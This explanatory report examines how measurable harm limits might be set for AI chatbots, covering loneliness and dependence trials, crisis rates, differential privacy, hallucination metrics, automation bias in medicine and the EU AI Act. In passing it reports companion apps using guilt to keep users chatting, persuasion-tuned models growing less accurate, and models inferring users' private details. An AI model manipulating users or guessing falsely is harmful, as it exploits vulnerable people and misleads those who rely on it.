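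The GAD-7 is a similar questionnaire for anxiety. Suicide risk is harder to measure. The last question of the PHQ-9 asks about thoughts of death or self-harm. A positive answer is a reason for a doctor to ask more, but it doesn't predict what the person will do.

A cut-off also doesn't show how much a score must change for a patient to notice, which researchers call the minimal important difference. For the PHQ-9, doctors commonly use 5 points, the width of one band. Someone who goes from 9 to 10 crosses the cut-off but may feel no different, while someone who goes from 2 to 8 is noticeably worse but stays below it. A limit could be based on either measure, and the choice would change who is counted.

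Loneliness and dependence scales have no comparable cut-off to borrow. The widely used UCLA loneliness scale measures how often people feel, for example, left out or isolated. Scales of emotional dependence on a chatbot measure whether people feel they need it and are upset without it, and scales of problematic use measure compulsive use that gets in the way of life. An interviewer can't overrule someone who says they are lonely, so the sensitivity of a cut-off can't be calculated. A committee would have to choose a cut-off by convention, as noise researchers did.

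### Lonely people and chatbots

Surveys regularly find that people who use chatbots for company are lonelier. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains both.

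There is good evidence that some users are lonely before they start using chatbots. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people with smaller social networks were more likely to use chatbots for companionship, though they didn't use chatbots more intensively overall.

Following the same people over time only partly settles whether chatbot use leads to loneliness or the reverse. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When the study used a single question about emotional isolation, an increase in chatbot use predicted more loneliness later. When it used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, chatbot use did not predict later connection, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. Elizabeth Dunn, one of the researchers, told the Association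 for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that the first result was the more surprising and important one. The second uses the better measure, though, so the evidence that loneliness drives chatbot use looks firmer than the evidence that chatbot use drives loneliness.

For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Users who kept up intensive use had lower well-being. They also spent less time with other people, which statistically accounted for most of the link between intensive use and lower well-being. But the follow-up survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time, so the same pattern could also appear if people became depressed, stopped seeing friends and then turned to a chatbot. The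 associations were also very small.

Experiments get around this by randomly assigning people to use the chatbot or not. Their results so far are mixed. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found that companion apps relieve loneliness about as well as talking to another person. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) tested whether using a companion for three weeks would help or harm people's social lives. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people either chatted with the companion or played word games every day, and four weeks after the study the word games had proved more habit-forming.

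### Minutes of use

Time spent using a chatbot is the obvious candidate for a measure of dose, because a phone can record it, a developer can cap it, and a law can require a break after a certain number of minutes. The largest early test of this measure came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

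People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, socialised less, and had higher scores for dependence and problematic use. This finding got the most attention, but it is the one that did not rest on random assignment. The researchers set a minimum of five minutes, and participants chose how much longer to spend. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't account for later events, such as a breakup in the second week that makes someone both lonelier and more talkative.

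Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks among participants as a whole. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain the drop as well as the chatbot could. Use was also low, with an average of 5.3 minutes a day and a maximum of about 28, so the study provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and removed the chatbot. For the trial in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, they recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked AI assistants for 14 days in one group and for one day in the other. Relative to the one-day group, the 14-day group became less lonely by about 0.10 standard deviations and reported more contact with people. Some participants described asking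 relatives for recipes or talking ideas through with colleagues instead of asking the AI. Two weeks after the block ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

A tenth of a standard deviation is small. Given the spread of scores in the trial by Fang and colleagues, it would be equivalent to six people in ten changing one of eight answers on a loneliness questionnaire by one step. Zhao and colleagues had planned for an effect three times as large, and trials that are too small for the effect they find often overestimate it. The two groups also dropped out at different rates, 14 per cent in the long block and 26 per cent in the short one, and everyone knew which group they were in. Still, this is the best evidence so far that ordinary chatbot use can make people a little lonelier, because the researchers chose at random who stopped.

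However, the result weakens the case for a limit on minutes. People who used AI for longer each day did not benefit more from stopping, but those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did. If that holds up, the dose builds up over months, more like noise exposure over a working life than a robot squeezing a hand, and a daily cap would miss it.

### What people talk about and how the model behaves

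The type of conversation is a weaker candidate, since the trials disagree. Fang and colleagues found that people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who could choose any topic. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, compared emotional conversations with debates about British policy and found that the emotional ones left people 8.6 points more reliant on the AI, on a scale of 0 to 100. The trials may disagree only because their comparison groups differed.

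The same trial, by researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, is the closest thing in this field to the Mainz experiment. The researchers wanted to vary how much a model behaves like a friend. Instructions are a crude way to do that, and users can talk a model out of them, so the researchers used a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push every reply in one direction. Multiplying the vector by 1 made the model joke, claim feelings and show interest in the user, while multiplying it by −1 made the model cold and formal. The five doses were −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In a preliminary study of 297 people, perceived friendliness rose in proportion to the dose.

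Then 2,028 British adults each talked to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each Friday they rated statements such as "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Sadness at parting was 6 points higher, out of 100, for the friendly versions than for the cold ones, and it grew over the month. People found the friendly versions more engaging at first, but most of that difference had disappeared by the twentieth session.

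The dose-response curves rise and then fall. Attachment peaked at a dose of 0.5, and at 1 people started to find the model off-putting. More pressure on a hand never hurts less, so a simple ceiling works for robots. A ceiling of 0.8 on this scale would ban the model at 1 while allowing the most captivating one, at 0.5. The researchers also had another AI model score the friendliness of 100 commercial models on the same kind of scale. The median model released in 2025 corresponded to a dose of 0.28, on the rising part of the curve.

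That comparison is a step towards a dose that applies to any model, which persuasion research lacks. But all the volunteers talked to versions of one model, Meta's Llama 3.1, so the trial can't show whether two different models with the same score affect people the same way.

Friendliness had no detectable effect on mental health. The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety and well-being into one emotional health score, and the difference between friendly and cold models was zero. But people who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. That is about a quarter of a point on the PHQ-9, if depression scores vary as they do among people without depression in the PHQ-9 studies. An average difference this small could mean that everyone felt very slightly worse, or that one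 person in 20 got worse by the 5 points that matter to patients.

Kirk and colleagues lean towards a milder reading, that emotional conversations may have done no damage and only brought less benefit than political ones. A separate group talked to the AI only once. A month later, their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had spent the month having emotional conversations, and worse than that of people who had talked about politics. Participants weren't randomly assigned between the studies, so this comparison is only suggestive.

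They also found that about 23 per cent of people showed a pattern of growing dependency, meaning that they became sadder at parting while liking the AI less. For every 23 people who talked to a friendly model instead of a cold one, one more showed the pattern. For a friendly model combined with emotional topics, it was one more for every 11. Doctors call this figure the number needed to harm. It would suit a limit well, since a committee could require that it not fall below, say, 100. But the "harm" here is a trend in a few ratings over four weeks, and nobody knows how many of these people would go on to suffer from it.

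### Harms that are too rare for a trial

The outcomes that worry people most are psychosis and suicide. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of a crisis in a given week:

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users |
|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
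| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% |

The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* points out that, with more than 800 million weekly users at the time, these shares come to about 560,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning. The figures count people whose conversations show these signs and don't measure ChatGPT's effect on them. Some would have been in crisis without ChatGPT, some may be alive because of it, and for some it may have made things worse.

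The estimates are also rough. OpenAI explains that a system sensitive enough to catch rare cases will flag some conversations wrongly. When cases are this rare, wrong flags can far outnumber correct ones. If 150 users in 100,000 were planning suicide and a detector were as accurate as the PHQ-9, it would flag 128 of them, along with about 15,000 users who were not.

To find out whether a chatbot causes such crises, researchers would have to compare groups. Suppose that a crisis affects 0.1 per cent of people without the chatbot and 0.2 per cent with it, and that there are n people in each group:

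1. The groups will have about 0.001n and 0.002n crises, so the expected difference is 0.001n.
2. Chance makes that difference vary from one trial to the next, with a standard deviation of about √(0.003n).
3. To have an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result (80 per cent power), the expected difference must be 2.8 standard deviations.
4. Setting 0.001n = 2.8 × √(0.003n) gives n = 2.8² × 0.003 / 0.001², or about 23,500.

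At that size the researchers would expect 47 crises in one group and between 23 and 24 in the other. The number of people needed grows about tenfold each time the harm becomes ten times rarer:

| Harm without the chatbot | Harm with it | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 78,400 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 235,000 |

The Mainz study needed only 100 volunteers because everyone feels pain if the plunger pushes hard enough, so each volunteer provided a threshold. In a trial of a rare harm that affects 2 people in 1,000, the other 998 provide no threshold, only the fact that they were unharmed.

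At the rates that Zhao and colleagues paid their participants, a trial of 47,000 people would cost about 3 million dollars, a small sum for a company with hundreds of millions of users. A longer trial would record more crises per participant and so need fewer people. The larger obstacle is ethical, because the organisers of a trial designed to detect a doubling of crises think it might cause about 23 of them.

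### Tests with simulated users

Developers therefore test the model instead of the user. OpenAI uses automated graders to score its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas. Between the August 2025 version of GPT-5 and its October update, the share of replies that met the company's standards rose from 27 to 92 per cent for severe mental health symptoms, from 77 to 91 per cent for suicide and self-harm, and from 50 to 97 per cent for emotional reliance. OpenAI chose conversations that earlier models had handled badly, so the scores are a poor guide to typical ones. Clinicians who rated replies as desirable or undesirable agreed with each other 71 to 77 per cent of the time, while random ratings would agree about 50 per cent of the time.

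*CoMPASS* (2026) tests how models respond over many messages to a simulated user who is cut off from other people and comes to depend almost completely on the chatbot. It does not try to settle whether companions are harmful on average, but argues that it is wrong either way for a chatbot to encourage this isolation and dependence. The same reasoning supports a ban on false deadlines and could support a limit on such replies.

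There is little evidence on whether the scores predict harm to real people. A reading of 140 newtons on a robot's measuring device can be interpreted because volunteers have felt that force. OpenAI's 92 per cent is measured against a written standard that clinicians helped to draw up, and nobody knows how many fewer crises it corresponds to. In the Oxford trial, people became more attached to the half-strength model than to the friendliest one, which a test that counted friendliness as a risk would have marked as the worst. Other behaviours may be better predictors. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit in which five of six companion apps answered a user's goodbye with tactics such as guilt, and these tactics kept people chatting for longer.

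### A dose that researchers may not raise

The Mainz machine could push harder every second because the volunteer held the button and the pain stopped when the plunger drew back. This method doesn't work for depression or dependence, which take weeks to appear. By the time a researcher sees them in someone's answers, the person has had weeks of a dose that was too high. They may persist after the person stops using the chatbot, and suicide can't be reversed. Finding the threshold for the people most at risk would also mean recruiting them and trying to make them ill.

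In the four-week Oxford trial, every conversation had a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers. Participants used it only for technical faults, and 93 per cent said afterwards that they had enjoyed the study. That is reassuring about those four weeks, but wanting to carry on is part of dependence, so a dependent person might be the least likely to press the button.

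Zhao and colleagues studied the effect of lowering the dose of AI use, which is easier to justify than raising it. However, they accepted only people who were willing to give up AI for 40 dollars a week, and the most dependent users would probably refuse. Taking a companion away may also harm users. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) predicts that the consequences will differ between users and depend on how the disruption happens.

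A committee would need an early, reversible warning sign to serve the purpose that pain serves in robot standards. Sadness at parting from the chatbot is one candidate. It responds to the dose, can be measured with one question, and in the Oxford trial predicted how much people intended to seek AI company in future. But people also feel sad when a good television series ends, and the trial found no accompanying damage to health.

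Less time with other people seems a better candidate. People can count the friends they saw this week more easily than they can judge their own dependence. Less contact is also a plausible route to worse harm. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, reported contacts rose within two weeks of the AI disappearing, so the effect is at least partly reversible. A busy month at work can have the same effect, so the measure would work for comparing groups of users but not for warning an individual.

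Neither sign has the link to injury that makes pain useful. Researchers could look for that link without assigning anyone to use a chatbot, by asking a large group of existing users about both signs every few weeks and recording who later has a crisis. Lonely people's preference for chatbots would matter less here, because a warning sign has to precede a crisis but doesn't have to cause it. If 0.15 per cent of the group had a crisis during the study, researchers would need about 67,000 people to observe 100 crises.

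## Measuring informational harm

The two kinds of informational harm are the exposure of private facts and false statements. Researchers can set a mathematical limit in advance on how much a person's data reveals, without studying volunteers, whereas to look for harm from companion chatbots they have to follow thousands of people over time. False statements are easy to count, but no formula connects the count to what happens to people.

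### Minimum group sizes

Health agencies have long protected patients by refusing to publish small counts. The US agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, does not let anyone publish a count of 1 to 10 patients from its data. This is a simple harm limit, and a reader can check any table against it.

It is also easy to get around. Suppose a clinic reports 30 patients with HIV in January and 31 in February. Both numbers are well above the minimum, but a neighbour who knows that only one person joined the clinic in between has learned that person's diagnosis. A higher minimum doesn't help. Ted, in *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, notes that an attack of this type that works on groups of 20 will also work on groups of 30. (Ted is the pen name of Damien Desfontaines, a privacy consultant.)

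Removing names from data doesn't protect people much either. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney found the governor of Massachusetts in a medical database without names by matching sex, postcode and date of birth with the public voter register, according to *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft from the US standards institute NIST. Those three facts single out 87 per cent of Americans.

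### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which dates from 2006, is a property of the procedure that turns people's records into a published result. A procedure has this property if every possible result is about as likely with a given person's data as without it. Formally, for any two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's data, and any set of results S:

Pr[M(D₁) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) in S]

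M is the procedure, and ε (epsilon) is a number its designer chooses. The smaller ε is, the less the result can depend on any one person.

The clinic could meet the condition in the usual way, by adding random noise to each monthly count. With the standard kind of noise and ε = 1, the published count is within 3 of the true count 95 per cent of the time, and with ε = 0.1 it is within 30. The neighbour who sees 29 in January and 33 in February learns very little about the new patient.

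Suppose the neighbour had thought that there was a 1 per cent chance of the new patient having HIV. The most that the February count can do to this suspicion follows from the formula:

1. A chance of 1 per cent is the same as odds of 1 to 99.
2. A piece of evidence multiplies the odds by how much likelier it is if the suspicion is true than if it is false. Differential privacy caps this factor at e^ε, which is 2.72 for ε = 1.
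3. The new odds are at most 2.72 to 99, which is a chance of 2.72/101.72, or 2.7 per cent.

For larger values of ε, the ceiling quickly becomes useless:

| ε | Odds grow by a factor of at most | A 1% suspicion rises to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 55 | 36% |
| 7 | 1,100 | 92% |
| 10 | 22,000 | 99.6% |
| 19.61 | 330 million | 99.99997% |

With ε near 20, an attacker who gave a fact a one-in-a-million chance of being true could become nearly certain of it without breaking the guarantee. The table gives the worst case, in which the attacker already knows everything except that fact. Ted reports that differential privacy resists practical attacks surprisingly well even at large values of ε, for reasons that researchers don't fully understand.

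The doses also add up. If the same patient stays in the clinic's counts for a year, twelve releases at ε = 1 allow a total ε of 12. ε is useful as a dose because a designer can set it and it means the same thing whichever company's software adds the noise.

But ε limits what others can learn, and the harm depends on which fact they learn. Someone may lose a job over a leaked diagnosis but won't over a leaked favourite emoji, though the same ε can apply to both. The guarantee also doesn't stop inferences from general patterns. In an example from Near and Darais, statistics show that most people named Joe like pumpkin spice lattes. Anyone can then guess that a particular Joe does, whether or not his own purchases were in the data.

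### Choosing epsilon

Near and Darais report a consensus that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases, while values approaching 20 do not always give meaningful protection. They describe their guidance as a first step towards a standard, which would have to prescribe settings. NIST published the final version, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* by Near, Darais and colleagues, in March 2025.

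Specialists don't agree on a number. Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve of them for *We Need a Standard*, and their suggestions ran from 0.001 to 20. Five thought 4 or less was common or ideal. One said anything above 10 was "basically no privacy", while another would accept 20 for data with many variables.

Practice varies just as much, as Ted's *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* shows:

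| Release | ε | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, broadband coverage in the US | 0.2 | One user |
| Google, COVID-19 mobility reports | 2.64 | One user's data for one day |
| Israel's health ministry, births in 2014 | 9.98 | One birth |
| Apple, new words typed on keyboards | 16 | One user's data for one day |
| US Census 2020, persons in the redistricting data | 17.14 | One person |
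| LinkedIn, statistics for marketers | 34.9 | One user's data for one month, for each analyst |

The last column matters as much as the number. Apple's 16 looks slightly better than the census figure, but it covers a single day. Adding up the daily figures gives 480 for someone who contributes every day for a month, although more careful accounting would give a lower total.

The US census is the best-documented case of a large organisation choosing a value for its privacy-loss budget. The Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) reports budgets of 4.0 for data on persons and 0.5 for data on housing in the early test releases, and 10.3 and 1.9 in the next. In June 2021 the Census Bureau (2021) settled on 17.14 and 2.47, a total of 19.61. Raising the total from 12.2 to 19.61 makes the limit on how much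 an attacker's odds can grow about 1,650 times higher.

Complaints about accuracy drove the increases. According to the California Department of Finance's *Disclosure Avoidance Through Differential Privacy*, the bureau tuned the April 2021 release to an accuracy target. In any area with at least 500 people, the published share of the largest racial or ethnic group had to be within 5 percentage points of the count at least 95 per cent of the time. A robot standards committee that worked only this way would start from the speed the production line needs and allow whatever force results. The bureau also attacked its own data and, according to Ted, used the results in choosing the settings. Still, the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) found it hard to know how much protection people got at such values. The demographer Steven Ruggles had criticised earlier versions as inaccurate,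 and News Center Maine quotes him as saying that the inventors of differential privacy would regard so high an ε as "pointless".

*A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (Wang, June 2026) reports that a new order bans the Census Bureau from using statistical noise to protect people's privacy. In August, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*, officials conceded that the rule will make it impossible to publish some data. If a bureau can't add noise to a small count, it has to withhold it, which brings back minimum group sizes and their weaknesses.

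### Language models trained under a limit

A language model can memorise parts of its training text, including names and addresses, and repeat them to strangers. Developers can limit this by training with differential privacy. At each training step, the software caps the influence of each example and then adds noise.

Google trained VaultGemma, a small model with one billion parameters, with differential privacy from start to finish. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports an ε of at most 2 for each stretch of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), with an allowed failure probability of about one in ten billion. To test for memorisation, the team gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or near copies. Every earlier Gemma model trained without the guarantee had produced some.

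The privacy guarantee made VaultGemma less capable. Its developers rate it level with ordinary models from about five years earlier. It scored 11 per cent on a set of trivia questions, compared with 40 per cent for a Gemma model of the same size without the guarantee and 6 per cent for GPT-2, released in 2019.

An ε of 2 here protects a stretch of text rather than a person, so it is less strict than it sounds. If someone's address appears on 50 web pages, the guarantee for the address is far weaker than for any single page. The team also used some documents up to seven times and counted each copy separately, so adding the ε values for a document used seven times gives about 14.

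The guarantee doesn't cover what a user types into a conversation, or facts that the model infers. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave language models comments by real Reddit users and had them guess facts such as income, sex and place of residence. The best model's first guess was right up to 85 per cent of the time. In one example, a commenter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, which lets a model guess that the commenter lives there. The model doesn't need to have seen that person's data in training, so a perfectly private model could make the same guess, and nobody has an equivalent of ε for this kind of inference.

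A stricter privacy limit can also make a model produce more false claims. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained an older model, GPT-J, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and had it write articles from their titles. For articles on AI topics, automated checks found 37.7 per cent of the model's claims correct after ordinary training, 33.8 per cent with ε = 16 and 31.6 per cent with ε = 8. For science articles the drop was smaller, from 56.1 to about 53.5 per cent. Some of these differences could be due to chance, but human raters found the same pattern.

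The private model generated false statements in place of rare facts it hadn't been able to learn, rather than leaving those facts out. For a developer who had to meet limits on both leaks and false statements, meeting one limit would make the other harder to meet.

### What an error rate counts

The two main ways to measure false statements are fact-checking software and quizzes with known answers. Fact-checking software, like the kind Ramesh and colleagues used, splits a text into single claims and compares each with a source. Persuasion researchers used this kind of software to find that models tuned to persuade become less accurate.

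*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a quiz from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A right answer earns a point, a wrong answer loses one, and "I don't know" scores zero. The final score ranges from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that most tests reward guessing because a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank.

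The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model guesses instead of admitting ignorance when it fails to answer a question correctly. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). It reported 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026).

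Readers can easily take 59 per cent to mean that most of the model's answers are false. Two invented models, each with 1,000 questions, show what the rate leaves out:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 700 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 150 | 80 |
| "I don't know" | 150 | 720 |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 10% |
| Score from −100 to 100 | 55 | 12 |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | 18% | 29% |

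Model B has by far the lower hallucination rate, yet someone who gets an answer from it is more likely to be misled. The lowest rate on an older copy of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard is 1 per cent, for a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B. A model can get such a low rate by declining nearly every question it can't answer correctly, even if that leaves very few that it does answer. If a harm limit used the hallucination rate alone, MiniCPM5-1B would pass and much more useful models would fail.

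The questions are also deliberately hard, so the rate is a poor guide to how often a model is wrong in everyday use. A quiz about professional subjects is not designed to detect a false claim that a particular private citizen has a criminal record, which can cause harm even if a model makes it only once.

### Why an error rate is not a dose

A force of 140 newtons acts on whoever is in the robot's way. A false statement harms someone only after a chain of further events. Suppose, with invented figures, that people ask a chatbot 100,000 questions about drug doses and that 2 per cent of its answers are wrong. Half the people with a wrong answer believe it, a tenth of the believers take the dose, and one in 20 of those falls ill:

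100,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 5 people

The developer controls only the error rate, 0.02. If the questions were about film history, nobody would fall ill, whatever the error rate. If the chatbot halved its errors, people might trust it more, and if they believed every wrong answer, five people would still fall ill.

An error rate is closer to the number of times a robot bumps into people than to the force of each bump. The robot table limits force and leaves frequency to workplace design. A limit on the error rate would restrict how often errors happen but not how serious they are, so a wrong release date would count the same as a wrong insulin dose.

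### Decisions made on wrong advice

Researchers can measure the later links in the chain, and some of the best experiments are in health. These experiments face fewer ethical obstacles than studies of depression, because a volunteer can make a disastrous decision about a hypothetical patient without harming anyone.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with breathing failure and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without help, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. Their accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points when they saw predictions from an ordinary AI model, and fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example towards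 pneumonia in the very old. Showing them an explanation of each biased prediction did not significantly help.

These figures allow the kind of rough calculation needed to set a limit. If the advice is biased in a share f of cases and ordinary in the rest, the gain and the loss cancel out when 2.9 × (1 − f) = 11.3 × f, which gives f = 0.20. An assistant that was biased in more than about one case in five would therefore leave clinicians worse off than having no assistant. This assumes that clinicians' trust in the advice would not depend on how often it was biased. The criterion is also lenient, since it allows harm to some patients as long as others gain as much.

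The loss in accuracy from wrong advice depends heavily on who gets it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced readers were correct 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong, while very experienced readers fell from 82 to 45 per cent. A committee setting a limit would have to decide, as with pain thresholds, whether to protect the average user or the most easily misled.

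Patients may also reach wrong conclusions when they consult a model that gives correct answers on its own. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what they would do. Working alone, the three models in the study named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, and did no better than a control group that used whatever source it liked. Today's models are much stronger, so the figures are probably out of date. But the gap of 60 points arose when people used the models, so an error rate measured on the model alone can't detect it.

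All three experiments used cases on paper, whereas a doctor with a real patient can order another test or ask a colleague. The experiments also measured wrong decisions, not injuries. Even so, a wrong diagnosis is much closer to harm than a changed opinion about basic income, and researchers can usually agree on which diagnosis was wrong.

### How far each kind gets

| Step | Exposure of private facts | False statements |
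|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the effect | Others learn something from a person's record that they could not have learned without it | A wrong decision, where experts can say which decision was right |
| 2. Choose the dose | ε, with a statement of what it covers | None that works across subjects |
| 3. Build an instrument | Mathematical proof, supplemented by test attacks | Quizzes and fact-checkers for the model, paper cases for the user |
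| 4. Measure people | Unnecessary for the bound, but leaves the harm from a leak unmeasured | Done for a few tasks and tools |
| 5. Decide whom to protect | Everyone gets the same worst-case bound, but nobody has settled the number | Open |
| 6. Convert to a design limit | Amount of noise | Possible only task by task |
| 7. Test the product | Check the proof and the code | Easy for error rates, slow for decisions |

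For published statistics and training data, the main gap is at the fifth step. A committee could fill it now by choosing a limit, for example an ε of 1 per person. It would have to accept less precise statistics and weaker models, and users of the data would push back hard, as they did with the census. Facts that a model infers from a conversation fall outside the left-hand column and fail at the second step.

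The lack of a measurable dose for false statements matters less if each limit applies to a single task. A committee could set a maximum error rate for an assistant that reads mammograms, based on experiments with the radiologists who will use it. A single error rate for a general chatbot would have little to do with harm, because the chatbot answers questions on every subject for people whom nobody has tested.

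## Rules that stand in for a measured limit

Nobody has a dose-response curve for manipulation, or for the harm that chatbots may do to mental health, but lawmakers and developers have written rules for both. Some are legal standards stated in words. Others are capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which a developer promises extra safeguards. A few are numerical limits that aren't based on measurements of harm.

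One way to judge such rules is to ask whether two testers who examined the same product separately would reach the same verdict. Two robot installers who measure the same contact with the same device should agree. If testers would often disagree, a developer can't know when it has complied. Agreement doesn't guarantee that a rule is protective, though, since testers can agree on a number that prevents no harm.

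### "Significant harm" in the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission divides the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
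2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The company doesn't have to intend any of this, so a chatbot that picked up manipulative techniques from its training data can also fall under the ban.

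The third condition borrows from consumer law, in which courts ask how an "average consumer" would react. The authority judges how a typical member of the targeted group would react, or looks at a single person if the manipulation was tailored to them. The Commission notes that the average-consumer test is not statistical, so an authority doesn't have to show that any particular percentage of people were misled. The ban therefore has no equivalent of the 75th percentile in the robot table.

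The AI Act does not define "significant harm". The Commission lists five considerations: how severe the harm is, its context and cumulative effects, its scale and intensity, how vulnerable the affected people are, and how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally do not qualify. The onset of pain, the effect ISO chose for robots, would therefore not count as significant harm under the Act. The Commission acknowledges that psychological harm is harder to measure and has to be assessed case by case.

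Two authorities would probably agree about a chatbot that encourages suicide, or one that imitates a relative's voice to steal money. They could easily disagree about a companion app that makes its users feel guilty when they say goodbye. Both might call the tactic manipulative, but one might think it only adds a few minutes of chat, while the other thinks it is starting to make users dependent. Two identical chatbots could also get different verdicts, because the Commission considers whether the company could have foreseen the harm and took appropriate measures against it.

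The think tank Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* finds that the ban has a high threshold with "highly subjective elements". Another article in the same series calls supervision and enforcement "highly fragmented and decentralized". National authorities handle most of both, but in cross-border cases the Commission decides whether the system is prohibited, which can resolve conflicting verdicts.

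Vague wording can cover a technique nobody has thought of yet. By contrast, ISO's force limits don't cover a robot that drags the skin, because the pain studies only tested pressing. But the Commission wants the ban on manipulative AI read narrowly because it carries the highest fines, which leaves much ordinary manipulation to consumer and data protection law.

### Capability thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first version of its policy on severe risks, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and graded each from low to critical. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's recent models had reached "medium" for persuasion when the company dropped the category in April 2025.

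OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits tracking to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. The company now handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The announcement doesn't identify which criterion persuasion fails. Persuasion seems unlikely to fail on measurability, since researchers can measure a chatbot's effect on opinions quite well. It fits "instantaneous or irremediable" less well, because opinion shifts mostly fade, although a manipulated election would be hard to rerun. A researcher at RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

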